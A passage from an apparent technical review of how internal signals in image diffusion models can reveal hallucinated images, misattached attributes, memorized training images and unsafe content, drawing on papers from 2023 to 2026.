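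In the single-pixel example, when little noise is left, the ideal preview jumps almost directly from black to white as the noisy reading crosses zero. A network tends to learn a gentler slope, so it predicts grey for readings near zero, and the final pixel can end up grey. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact formula for their data, no in-between numbers appeared.

In that region, small changes in the noisy state cause large changes in the prediction, so the preview keeps moving late in the run. They measured this as the variance of the predicted clean image over $n$ chosen steps:

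$$V=\frac1n\sum_{t}\big\|\hat x_0(t)-\bar x_0\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar x_0$ is the average prediction over those steps. For the clustered numbers, a threshold on $V$ removed 95% of the impossible results and kept 98% of the valid ones. For photographs of hands, from a model trained only on hands, it removed 80% of the faulty images and kept 81% of the good ones.

The hand test included just 40 faulty images and 88 good ones. If one hand in a hundred were faulty, a filter with these error rates would flag more than 20 good hands for each faulty one. The right steps to monitor also varied. Aithal and colleagues used the last 15 steps for the numbers but a much earlier stretch for pictures of simple shapes. *RODS* (2025) reports that faulty faces often start to go wrong in the middle of the run.

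*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) compared this variance filter with two others on 128 generated hands that people had labelled. One alternative reruns the generator from slightly different starting noises and measures how much the picture changes. It did slightly better than the variance filter but needs 32 extra runs per image.

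The best filter estimates how many independent ways the image could vary and still look valid to the network. Sobieski and colleagues add a little noise $\epsilon$ to the finished image, ask the network to predict that noise, and measure the error:

$$\text{local intrinsic dimension}\approx\mathbb E_\epsilon\,\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_t)\|^2 .$$

Suppose all valid data lie on a straight line in three-dimensional space. The network can detect noise that moves a point off the line, but noise along the line produces another valid point, so the network can't distinguish it from the data. One direction of noise remains unpredictable, and the average error is about 1, the dimension of a line. This error was higher for the faulty hands than for the good ones. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that the network lets hands vary in extra ways, such as in the number of fingers.

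An auditor with access to the network could apply this filter to a finished image without a saved trajectory, the record of how the image formed. The auditor could also calculate the variance without one, by adding noise to the finished image at several levels and using the network to predict the clean image from each.

Both filters may do less well in ordinary use, because Sobieski and colleagues chose the best noise level for each using the same images they scored it on. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) also points out that users may want images that blend two kinds of training image, so a filter for unusual mixtures might also remove legitimate new designs.

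Sobieski and colleagues also changed the sampler to lower the estimated dimension during generation, which reduced faulty images more than the standard methods they tested. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the dimension is connected to the faults. But their analysis shows that the change also pushes images towards the most typical examples, so it could produce fewer six-fingered hands just by making all hands more typical.

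### Where a wrongly attached colour begins

Suppose a prompt asks for a black car and a white clock, and the clock comes out black. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu, 2024) shows how the fault could have started in the text encoder, before the image network ran. The attention maps might still show "black" covering the clock, which would make the image network seem to be at fault.

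They studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, in which each word's attention map depends on its embedding, the list of numbers that the text encoder produces for it. Two words with identical embeddings would have identical maps. For words $i$ and $j$ with embeddings $k_i$ and $k_j$, Kim and colleagues derive, under simplifying assumptions,

$$\text{similarity of maps}\approx\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,(k_i-k_j)^{\top}M\,(k_i-k_j)\Big).$$

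The matrix $M$ depends on the layer's weights and on how much its image patches vary. The expression multiplied by $-\tfrac12$ is a squared distance between the embeddings. When this squared distance is 0, the maps are identical. Their similarity falls to 0.61 when it is 1 and to 0.14 when it is 4. In measurements from the generator, similar embeddings also tended to have similar maps, most strongly at the first step.

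Overlap between two words' maps should help when the words belong together and cause errors when they don't. In images with the right colours, the maps for the colour and its object tended to be more alike. In images with a missing object, the maps for the two objects overlapped more, as Tang and colleagues had also found. But the embeddings did little to help the image network distinguish these cases, since pairs such as "white" and "clock" had embeddings no more similar than pairs such as "car" and "clock".

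The text encoder did have the information. Its attention layers, which relate the words of a prompt to one another, linked "clock" to "white" more strongly than to unrelated words. Kim and colleagues think this information is mostly lost before the output because the encoder gives about 20 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the prompt as to an average word.

Their repair takes the links from the encoder's attention and adjusts the latent during the first half of the run until the image network's maps overlap in the same pattern. On 4,000 varied prompts, this raised the share of correct answers to questions about the image from 79% to 83%. The gain shows that the missing information is useful, but it doesn't establish that the encoder caused any particular fault, because the repair changes the latent. Feng and colleagues got a green area from the tokens for "a red apple",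 which is more direct evidence that an encoding can carry the wrong colour.

This account may not apply to newer generators. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 update the text tokens at every layer, so words that start out with similar embeddings can become distinct later, and distinct ones can become similar. Cui and colleagues show examples from FLUX in which an attribute in the picture was wrong and the map for its word was spread thinly across the image, but these are selected examples and could have several explanations.

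The closest evidence from a recent transformer-based system concerns image editing. *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026) studies Qwen-Image-Edit, which uses a vision-language model to encode the user's request. The encoder's earlier layers contain information about where the edit should go, but it degrades by the late layers. Reading the location from the intermediate layers and supplying it explicitly corrected a range of misplaced edits. In those cases, the image network could edit the right object once it had the location, so its limitations can't fully explain the original errors. These results don't establish that misplaced colours have the same cause.

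### Are the located layers the best ones to edit?

Developers who know which layers hold a concept might hope to repair the generator by changing only those layers. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to look for such layers. They generated an image normally, then generated it again with noise added to the embedding of a key word, such as an artist's name, so that the style disappeared. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one layer's activations from the normal run. If the style came back, they counted that layer as causal.

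In Stable Diffusion's image network, the causal layers were spread widely and differed between styles, objects, colours and actions. The text encoder had a single causal location, the first attention layer at the last token of the subject. Editing that layer removed or changed concepts in under a second, with results comparable to much slower methods.

This didn't carry over to other models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no single causal location in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd, another open generator. So they instead gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the concept, while the other layers received the original prompt. In SDXL, changing the prompt for three of the 70 cross-attention layers could remove a style, and changing it for five could remove an object. Five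 people checked 132 pairs of images from several models and confirmed the expected change in about 93% of cases.

The 2023 experiments found that cross-attention layers were not causally important, yet the later edits worked in these layers. The results can differ because causal tracing tests whether restoring a layer is enough to bring a concept back, while the prompt swap tests whether changing a layer's input removes the concept. The prompt swap is therefore more relevant for a developer who wants to remove a concept.

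Even the right layers may resist a particular edit. In each selected layer, Basu and colleagues replaced the old weights $\hat W$ with the $W$ that minimizes

$$\|X_{\text{orig}}W-X_{\text{target}}\hat W\|^2+\lambda\,\|W-\hat W\|^2 .$$

Here $X_{\text{orig}}$ contains embeddings from prompts with the concept, and $X_{\text{target}}$ contains embeddings from matching prompts without it. The first term makes "a house in the style of Van Gogh" act like "a house in the style of a painting", and the second keeps the weights close to their old values. The edit worked on SDXL and several versions of Stable Diffusion but did poorly on DeepFloyd, even though the prompt swap had found layers that controlled its concepts. This happened because the edit uses only the embedding of the subject's last token, while DeepFloyd's text encoder spreads the information over other tokens too.

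For transformer-based generators, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, scored each block by how much the concept's tokens add to the image patches, including the value vectors that attention maps leave out. They then gave the top-scoring blocks a neutral prompt to check that the concept disappeared. On PixArt-alpha, they also tried every set of six neighbouring blocks out of 28. The best set reduced similarity to an artist's style by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the top-scoring blocks.

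The score therefore found good blocks in one twenty-eighth of the time, but not the best ones. Sets of blocks that aren't next to each other might do better. Zarei and colleagues found that retraining only five located blocks removed a style about as well as retraining the whole network, with less damage to other content and about 30% less memory. Repeating this with five random blocks would show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right blocks rather than from changing fewer weights.

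The layers that matter most also differ between models. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) adapted the 2024 editing method to newer generators by switching off three neighbouring attention layers at a time and measuring how much worse the image matched its prompt. The most important layers were 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 but 1 to 3 in FLUX. The test used 100 random captions, so these layers matter for prompts in general and may not be the best ones for removing a particular concept.

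Locating layers can still help with narrow tasks. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies a small set of attention layers that determine which words appear in an image, and uses them to change the words while preserving the rest of the picture. A developer would have to test whether retraining those layers also makes garbled lettering readable, because different parts of the network may control which words appear and how clearly they are drawn.

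### Diagnosing one missing object

Suppose a user asks for a violin and a teapot on a shelf, and an automatic detector finds no teapot in the picture. The developer should first check the picture, in case the detector missed the teapot, and the rewritten prompt, in case the rewriter dropped the word "teapot".

The next test is to repeat the run with, say, 50 seeds and no other changes. If the teapot appears in most of the pictures, the generator can draw it from this prompt, so the encoder doesn't always lose the word and the original failure depended on the starting noise. If the teapot is missing from all 50, the true failure rate is at least 94% at the 95% confidence level, so an unlucky seed is no longer a plausible explanation. The fault could still be in the encoding, the image network or the sampler.

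The developer can then change the sampler. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) explains that, for a class of impossible images, a deterministic sampler can get stuck between two valid results, while added noise can push the run out. More steps may also help, but *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that going from 25 to 100 steps often failed to correct the number of fingers on hands, though it worked on simpler data. A new sampler also changes the image, much as a new seed does, so the developer needs to compare success rates over all 50 seeds. If the teapot appears 20 times with the old sampler and 22 times with the new one, the difference could easily be chance. A large increase would show that neither the encoding nor the network's weights make the teapot impossible to draw.

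To test the text encoding, the developer can generate "a teapot on a shelf". If teapots appear, the generator can draw them, and the problem is in combining the two objects. Very similar embeddings for "violin" and "teapot" would suggest a cause but not prove it. A stronger test is to replace the embedding of "teapot" in the longer prompt with the one from the shorter prompt. If the teapot now appears on many seeds, the image network can draw the two objects together. If it is still missing, a bad embedding for that word can't be the whole explanation, though the other words' embeddings could still be involved.

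If the encoding seems sound, the developer can intervene in the image network by copying a few components' outputs from the teapot-only run into the failing run. As a control, the developer can do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen components. If only the selected components bring the teapot back, the developer can rule out that any disturbance of that size would have worked. If neither set brings it back, the selected components may still be part of the cause, since others can compensate.

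Finally, the developer should test the repair on prompts and seeds that weren't used to find it. If it restores teapots next to violins but not lamps next to guitars, the developer has fixed one prompt and has not found a general remedy for missing objects. The retest should also check for other kinds of fault. When Betti and colleagues used HEaD+ on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts for two objects in a given arrangement, the share of images with both objects rose from 40% to 60%. But among the images with both objects, the share with the right arrangement fell from 48.5% to 33.2%.

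## Can internal signals reveal copied training images?

An image generator can produce a picture that fits the prompt and has no visible flaws but reproduces a photograph from the training data. Such memorization can expose private or copyrighted images. The copy can be verbatim, matching the training image almost pixel for pixel, or it can be a template copy, which repeats part of the image, such as the background, and varies the rest.

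An auditor who has the training data can compare each finished picture with it. Researchers usually do this with SSCD, a copy-detection network that gives near-identical images a similarity close to 1, and many count anything above 0.7 as a copy. But the training data may be private, and searching all of it for every picture is slow. Some internal signals can reveal a likely copy after a single generation step, without the training data. Finding the part of the generator that stores the copied image has proved much harder.

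### Why one caption leads to one picture

An ordinary prompt gives different pictures from different seeds, but a memorized prompt gives almost the same picture every time. The formula for the ideal preview helps explain this. With a prompt $c$, the preview is the average of the finished images that fit both the current state and the prompt, $\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t,c]$. If the training data pair $c$ with only one image $x^*$, that average has a single member:

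$$\hat x_0(x_t,c)=x^*\quad\text{for every }x_t .$$

From the first step onward, the preview is then the training image, whatever the starting noise, and every step moves the latent towards it. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) gives a fuller account for latent generators with guidance, also assuming ideal predictions.

Most training captions are unique, so a network that fitted its training data perfectly would copy nearly every training image. Real networks usually blend what they learned from similar captions. Researchers often link copying to images that appear many times in the training data.

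The prediction without a prompt is an average over all kinds of images, so it should differ a lot from a prediction that points to one image. For a diffusion model, the mixing equation gives

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big\|=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\big\|\hat x_0(x_t,c)-\hat x_0(x_t,\varnothing)\big\| .$$

The gap between the two noise predictions therefore measures how far the prompt moves the preview. As a simple example, suppose images have 100 pixels, each white ($+1$) or black ($-1$) with equal chance. Near pure noise, the preview without a prompt is grey ($0$) everywhere. An ordinary prompt that determines 10 of the pixels moves the preview by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. A memorized prompt determines all 100 and moves it by 10, so its gap is about three times as large.

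A large gap shows that the prompt determines most of the image. This usually accompanies copying, but a prompt for a plain white square would also determine all 100 pixels without copying anyone's picture.

### The gap as an alarm

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, built a detector from this gap by averaging it over $T$ steps:

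$$d=\frac1T\sum_{t}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big\| .$$

The detector flags a prompt when $d$ is above a chosen threshold. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly states the reverse.) Samplers that use ordinary guidance already compute both predictions, so the check adds almost no computation, though it would need adapting for FLUX.1-dev.

Wen and colleagues tested the detector on Stable Diffusion 1, using 500 prompts that Ryan Webster had identified as memorized in 2023 and 2,000 others, including photo captions, users' prompts and random strings. With one image and one step, the detector had an AUC of 0.960, meaning that a random memorized prompt had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a random prompt from the other group. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other prompts, it caught 76% of the memorized ones and took about 0.2 seconds. Averaging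 over the first ten steps raised the detection rate to 94%. Another method, which generates 16 pictures and checks how alike they are, caught 52% and took 40 seconds.

Memorized prompts are probably rare in ordinary use, so most alarms would likely be false despite these good rates. Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 is memorized and a service receives a million prompts. The first-step detector would catch 76 of the 100 memorized prompts and wrongly flag 9,999 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct. Even if it caught all 100, the proportion would still be just under 1%.

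Only a lower false positive rate would make much difference. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 13,000 ordinary prompts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low, a tester would need to run about 39,000 ordinary prompts without a false alarm.

The alarms could still save work. If the service searched its training data only for the 10,075 flagged prompts, it would avoid 99% of the searches but miss 24 of the 100 memorized prompts.

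The detection rate also varies between tests. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2025) tested the first-step detector on the same 500 memorized prompts and a different set of 500 ordinary ones. The detector caught 89.6% of the memorized prompts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 76% in the original test. With 500 ordinary prompts, a 1% false positive rate means five prompts, so a few unusual ones can shift the threshold considerably.

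The list of memorized prompts is also imprecise. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) reports that Webster labelled only 345 of the 500 prompts as copying of any kind, and 86 as exact copies of the image paired with the caption. Some of the 500 produce a copy only with particular seeds.

A detector could also score well partly by recognizing a style of writing, because the memorized prompts are captions from the web, while many of the ordinary ones came from users or a language model. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. It removes duplicates and mismatched captions from the memorized set, then compares the remaining 94 images with 94 other images from the training data.

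Newer detectors often use the same 500 prompts. One of these detectors, in *Broken Memories* (2026), monitors only how much the latent changes at each step, and it outperforms earlier methods in most of the settings tested. Most of this evidence comes from old versions of Stable Diffusion. In May 2026, Kim and No noted that nobody had yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization.

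### Sharp peaks

Jeon and colleagues explain the gap by the shape of the probability distribution over noisy latents. A memorized prompt produces a narrow, isolated peak, while an ordinary prompt produces a broad one.

The score, which points towards more common states, is the slope of this landscape (on a logarithmic scale). If the landscape is a Gaussian hill with variance $\sigma^2$ in some direction, the average squared slope is $1/\sigma^2$, so narrower hills are steeper. The noise prediction is the score multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so the gap that Wen and colleagues measure is also a difference between two slopes. Suppose that the hills with and without the prompt have the same centre, and that their variances in direction $i$ are $1/b_i$ and $1/a_i$. Then the average squared difference between the slopes is

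$$\sum_i\frac{(b_i-a_i)^2}{b_i}.$$

If the variance in a given direction is 1 without a prompt, that direction contributes 0.5 when an ordinary prompt halves the variance and 98 when a memorized prompt cuts it to 0.01.

If the prompt also moves the centre, the formula gains another term that grows with the distance moved. Close to pure noise, this term should usually be larger than the narrowing term, because it shrinks in proportion to $\bar\alpha_t$, while the narrowing term shrinks in proportion to $\bar\alpha_t^2$. A large gap at the first step may therefore mean only that the prompt moves the centre a long way, as in the 100-pixel example.

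Jeon and colleagues have better evidence for sharp peaks because they also estimated the landscape's curvature directly. They trained a small generator on many different handwritten 3s and a single 9 repeated many times. From the first step, the landscape curved downwards more sharply, and in more directions, around the copied 9 than around the 3s. The experiment is persuasive because they created the memorization and knew which digit it affected. They found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then built a detector that gives more weight to the gap in sharply curved directions.

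Near the end of a run, when little noise is left, the curvature differs greatly between directions, and the size of the gap no longer separates memorized prompts well. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, propose measuring its direction too. They argue that close to a memorized image, the slope without a prompt already points to that image, and the prompt only adds a push the same way. Their detector computes

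$$M=\gamma_1\cos(g_{\text{low}},s_{\text{low}})+\gamma_2\|g_{\text{high}}\| ,$$

where $g$ is the gap between the scores, $s$ is the score without a prompt, "low" and "high" are noise levels, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are weights. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Asthana and Belagiannis give the network pure noise twice, once labeled with the correct noise level and once labeled as almost noise-free. This is fast because they never run the generator to the low-noise stage, but their theory describes states close to a real image, and pure noise is not close to one. The measured detection rates therefore support this detector better than the theory does.

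These are the shares of memorized prompts that each method caught at a 1% false positive rate, using only the start of the run:

| Detector | SD 1.4, one image | SD 1.4, four images | SD 2.0, one image | SD 2.0, four images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap (Wen and colleagues) | 89.6% | 94.4% | 73.9% | 87.6% |
| Gap weighted by curvature (Jeon and colleagues) | 90.8% | 98.2% | 74.0% | 89.5% |
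| Size and direction (Asthana and Belagiannis) | 93.5% | 98.4% | 79.1% | 89.0% |

The newest method helps most when there is only one image, and it runs about five times faster than the curvature-based method. But each figure again allows five false alarms in 500 ordinary prompts. At that rate, if 1 prompt in 10,000 were memorized, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms from any detector in the table would be correct.

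### One threshold for a whole run

A service could check for copying at every step and stop the run at the first alarm, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of 18 independent checks had a 5% false positive rate, about 60% of runs with no copying would trigger at least one alarm. Checks at neighbouring steps tend to give the same result, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

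Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, solve this by setting one threshold for the whole run. At each step $t$, a small network reads the signals so far and gives a score $\hat q_t$ for how likely the run is to end in a copy. They record the highest score in each of $n$ ordinary runs,

$$Z_i=\max_t \hat q_t^{(i)} ,$$

and sort these from lowest to highest. For a target false positive rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the value in position

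$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

A new run triggers an alarm as soon as its score exceeds the threshold. In the experiment, $n$ was 383 and $\alpha$ was 5%, so $k$ was 365 and the threshold was the 19th highest of the 383 values. If the new run is ordinary, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 384 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 19 in 384, or 4.9%.

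This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration runs and the new run would not change their joint probabilities. The assumption holds in the experiment because every run used the same network and sampler with independent random noise. It could fail in a service if a developer calibrated the detector on 50-step runs and then switched to 25 steps, or if users started asking for different subjects. The guarantee covers only false alarms and gives no minimum for how many copies the detector will catch.

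Jing and colleagues tested the method on a generator that takes no prompts and was trained on tiny pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset. To encourage copying, its developers had added 50 duplicates of each of 100 images to the training data. One of the scores measures how unevenly the channels in a middle layer activate. With this score, the detector caught 99.6% of copies and wrongly flagged 5.0% of ordinary runs, averaged over five random splits of the data.

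They also tried dividing the 5% allowance equally among the 18 steps. This caught 99.4% of copies with only 1.7% false alarms, but the alarms came later on average. An operator who cares more about avoiding false alarms than about stopping early might well prefer the equal split.

The test left out borderline cases. Jing and colleagues counted a picture as a copy if its similarity to the nearest training image was above 0.9, and as ordinary if it was below 0.5. They excluded the 17,015 of 25,000 runs that fell in between. A monitor in real use would have to deal with those pictures too, and some of them would count as copies under the usual threshold of 0.7.

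If one run in 10,000 produces a copy, a 5% false positive rate would mean about 500 false alarms for each correct one. The method can be set to a lower false positive rate, $\alpha$, but calibration then requires at least $1/\alpha-1$ ordinary runs. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 runs, and about half the alarms would be correct if the detector still caught nearly every copy.

### Where does the network keep the copy?

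A company that runs its own generator can act on these alarms, but a developer who publishes the weights can't rely on them because users can switch the detector off. Researchers have therefore tried to find and remove the cause of the copying.

Particular words in a prompt may trigger the copying. Wen and colleagues ranked the words of a memorized prompt by how strongly the gap responds to small changes in each word's encoding. In their examples, changing the top two words stopped the copying, while changing other words, even the artist's name, did not. A user could rephrase the prompt using this ranking, but it doesn't show where the network stores the image.

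Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, specifically the parts that compute the value vectors for the text. Their method, NeMo, compares each neuron (one number in a layer's output) with its usual behaviour:

$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's average activation, ignoring signs, for a memorized prompt, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for ordinary prompts. NeMo switches off neurons with extreme values of $z$ until images generated from different seeds no longer start out in nearly the same direction. It then switches the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps as candidates only those that bring back the memorization signal.

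For verbatim copies, this left a median of four neurons per prompt. Setting them to zero reduced the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Two neurons, one related to depicting people and the other to podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts.

The random control is good evidence that these neurons matter when the network receives the original caption. Hintersdorf and colleagues thought that the neurons only trigger the copying and that other layers then carry it out.

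Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, searched the feed-forward layers instead. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input, then removed top-ranking weights that scored higher for memorized prompts than for an empty prompt. They found largely the same weights for different groups of memorized prompts, and concluded that memorized images share one small region of the network.

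Two papers from 2026 propose other locations for memorization. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) scored attention heads by how much their attention maps change when the prompt is present. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads in each of the first four attention layers substantially reduced copying. Weakening three random heads reduced it less, and weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect. Their final method removes only the part of a head's output that the prompt adds. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it lowered the average similarity to the training image from 0.51 to 0.16, but the pictures matched their prompts somewhat less well.

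Kim and No link copying to the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads short prompts to 77 tokens by repeating the end-of-text marker. When Kim and No blanked out the encodings of the words, the generator still produced pictures similar to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.42. When they kept the words and blanked out the end marker and the padding, similarity fell to 0.04 and the pictures became incoherent. Exact copying is also much rarer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which pads prompts differently, but this is weaker evidence because the developers of the version 2 models also removed more duplicates from the training data.

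These four findings don't have to conflict. The caption is processed by the text encoder, the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, and disabling any component that the copying depends on will stop it. This doesn't show whether that component stores the details of the copied picture.

### The images that pruning leaves behind

If pruning had removed an image from the network, no other input should easily bring it back. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, a team that includes all five authors of NeMo, tested this. They pruned generators with NeMo and with the weight-pruning method that Chavhan and colleagues used, then looked for inputs other than the original captions that would reproduce the training images. They counted an image as copied if at least one of ten seeds gave a similarity above 0.7:

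| Share of memorized images copied | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original captions, before pruning | 98% | 100% |
| Original captions, after NeMo | 20% | 6% |
| Other inputs, after NeMo | 99% | 100% |
| Original captions, after weight pruning | 0% | 0% |
| Other inputs, after weight pruning | 72% | 53% |

NeMo had mostly broken the link between the caption and the image, but the image was still in the model. An auditor who tested only the original captions would have concluded that weight pruning had removed every copy.

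A thorough enough search might make a generator produce almost any picture, so Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried to recover training images that the model had not memorized. With the same amount of searching as for memorized images, they recovered at most 2% of these. With more than ten times as much, they could reliably reproduce arbitrary images. The evidence for memorization is therefore that memorized images were much easier to recover than others, since recovering an image does not by itself prove that the model memorized it.

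Removing 10% of the weights instead of 1% got rid of the images but badly damaged the generator. Repeating NeMo with the newly found inputs didn't stop other inputs from producing the images.

The localization methods also differed in where they pruned. NeMo found neurons to remove in only four of the seven layers it searched, while weight pruning found weights to remove in every layer. The results depended on which input produced the copy, too. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran both methods on each of 100 inputs that all reproduced the same image. The sets of weights found for two of these inputs overlapped about as much as the sets for two different images. NeMo's overlap looked high in several layers, partly because the comparison counted two empty sets as perfect agreement.

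Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization is not local. Their results are strong evidence against these two methods, but the broader claim is less certain. They measured overlap using inputs for a single image, and many different triggers could still lead to one shared store that neither method can find. This makes no practical difference to a developer who has to remove the image now, because nobody has shown where such a store would be.

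Changing the whole network worked much better. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained all the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to turn the recovered inputs into pictures that were similar to the originals but not copies. They mixed in ordinary training images to preserve quality. After five passes, their search recovered only 2% of the memorized images, and image quality had not dropped on the standard measure they used. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the search recovered 6%. A method designed to remove individual training images left 39% recoverable, and methods for erasing broad concepts left at least 97%.

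The 2% figure comes from the same kind of search that supplied the training inputs, so a different search might recover more. The developer also needs to know which images to remove. In 2024, Hintersdorf and colleagues found no properly memorized prompts in Stable Diffusion 2, but later researchers tested their methods on 219 such prompts.

The size of the gap that detectors rely on can be a good warning of copying, but it may not be the cause. Wen and colleagues reduced copying by adjusting the encoded prompt until the gap shrank, which might suggest that a large gap produces the copy. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the size of the gap from its direction. Their method reduces copying by spreading attention more evenly over neighbouring words early in the run, then strengthening the influence of the prompt's words. When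 they restored the gap to its original size but kept its new direction, copying stayed low.

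## Can internal evidence show that a generator is free of unsafe content?

An auditor who suspects that a generator copied a photograph can compare the picture with the original, but unsafe content has no original to compare against. Nudity or gore can appear in any style or setting, so an auditor can't list every picture the generator shouldn't produce.

Developers can use internal evidence to predict that an image in progress will probably be unsafe, and auditors can use it to check fairly reliably whether a model has learned one named concept. Internal evidence gives much weaker support to the claim that a model no longer contains a concept, and calling a generator free of unsafe content requires that claim.

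### Is this image becoming unsafe?

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, trained a small network to recognize unsafe runs from the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50. Their unsafe examples were 1,400 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts for inappropriate images in seven categories, including violence and self-harm. Their safe examples were 1,400 captions of ordinary photographs. They then tested the detector on new prompts, half of them unsafe:

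| Measure | Ordinary unsafe prompts | Prompts disguised to pass text filters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91% | 94% |
| AUC | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| False positive rate when catching 95% of unsafe prompts | 26% | 7% |

The last row matters most to an operator. If 100 of 100,000 requests are unsafe, these rates mean about 26,000 false alarms for ordinary unsafe prompts and 7,400 for disguised ones.

Even these figures may overstate performance, because the labels came from the prompts and not from the images. In *Detect-and-Guide*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate four images for each of 931 sexual prompts from the same I2P collection. A nudity detector found 1,070 exposed body parts in the 3,724 images, so it found none in more than 70% of them. An internal detector that flags nearly all such prompts is therefore partly recognizing the type of prompt, not unsafe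 content in the image. Photo captions also describe everyday scenes, which makes them easy to tell apart from I2P prompts for reasons unrelated to safety.

The results at other steps support the same conclusion. Accuracy on the ordinary prompts fell from 91% at step 5 to 81% at step 15, then rose to 90% at step 50. The drop is hard to explain if the detector uses only the emerging picture, which gets clearer as the run goes on.

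Yang, Shi and colleagues' detector had an average accuracy of 92%, far above that of the seven prompt-reading tools they compared it with. Much of that gap comes from each tool's threshold for flagging a prompt. OpenAI's moderation tool had an accuracy of only 62% because it flagged too few prompts, but its AUC of 0.91 shows that it ranked them quite well.

The final image provides a better training label. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a probe on the predicted clean latent to estimate the unsafe-content score that two safety checkers give that image.

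### Early detectors and finished-image classifiers

Most of these detectors work on only one family of generators, since latents differ in shape and meaning between models. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, get around this by turning every latent $z_t$ into a small, rough picture with a linear formula,

$$\hat x_t=Wz_t+b .$$

Each generator needs its own $W$ and $b$, but about 100 pairs of latents and images are enough to fit them. A filter then removes fine detail, which noise corrupts most, and one shared classifier checks the result. The classifier trains first on clean or nearly finished pictures, then on noisier ones. The formula decodes in 0.2 seconds, compared with 8.1 seconds for the usual decoder.

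On nine generators, FlowGuard's F1 score was more than 30% higher than that of earlier methods. F1 combines the share of unsafe images that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The share of correct alarms depends on how common unsafe images are in the test, so an operator can't infer a false positive rate from it.

Yang, Pan and colleagues also report that classifiers built for finished images do little better than chance on noisy intermediate ones. That is a good reason not to run such a classifier early, but an operator can still run it at the end, when it judges the picture the user would receive. An early detector can only predict that picture. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested no finished-image classifier, so their error rates can't show what an operator would lose by replacing one.

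Early detection saves little computation when unsafe requests are rare, although saving computation is the usual argument for it. If 100 of 100,000 runs are unsafe, stopping all of them at step 5 of 50 saves 0.09% of the total. A detector with a 26% false positive rate would also stop about a quarter of the harmless runs. Early detection makes more sense for a service under heavy attack, or for choosing which finished images should get a slower, more careful check.

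A single check early in generation would also miss unsafe details that form later. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) reads activations from the first steps, on the grounds that changing the prompt after them leaves the image mostly unchanged. That holds for layout, but Görgün and colleagues could still add accessories to a picture about halfway through.

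### Steering an image away from unsafe content

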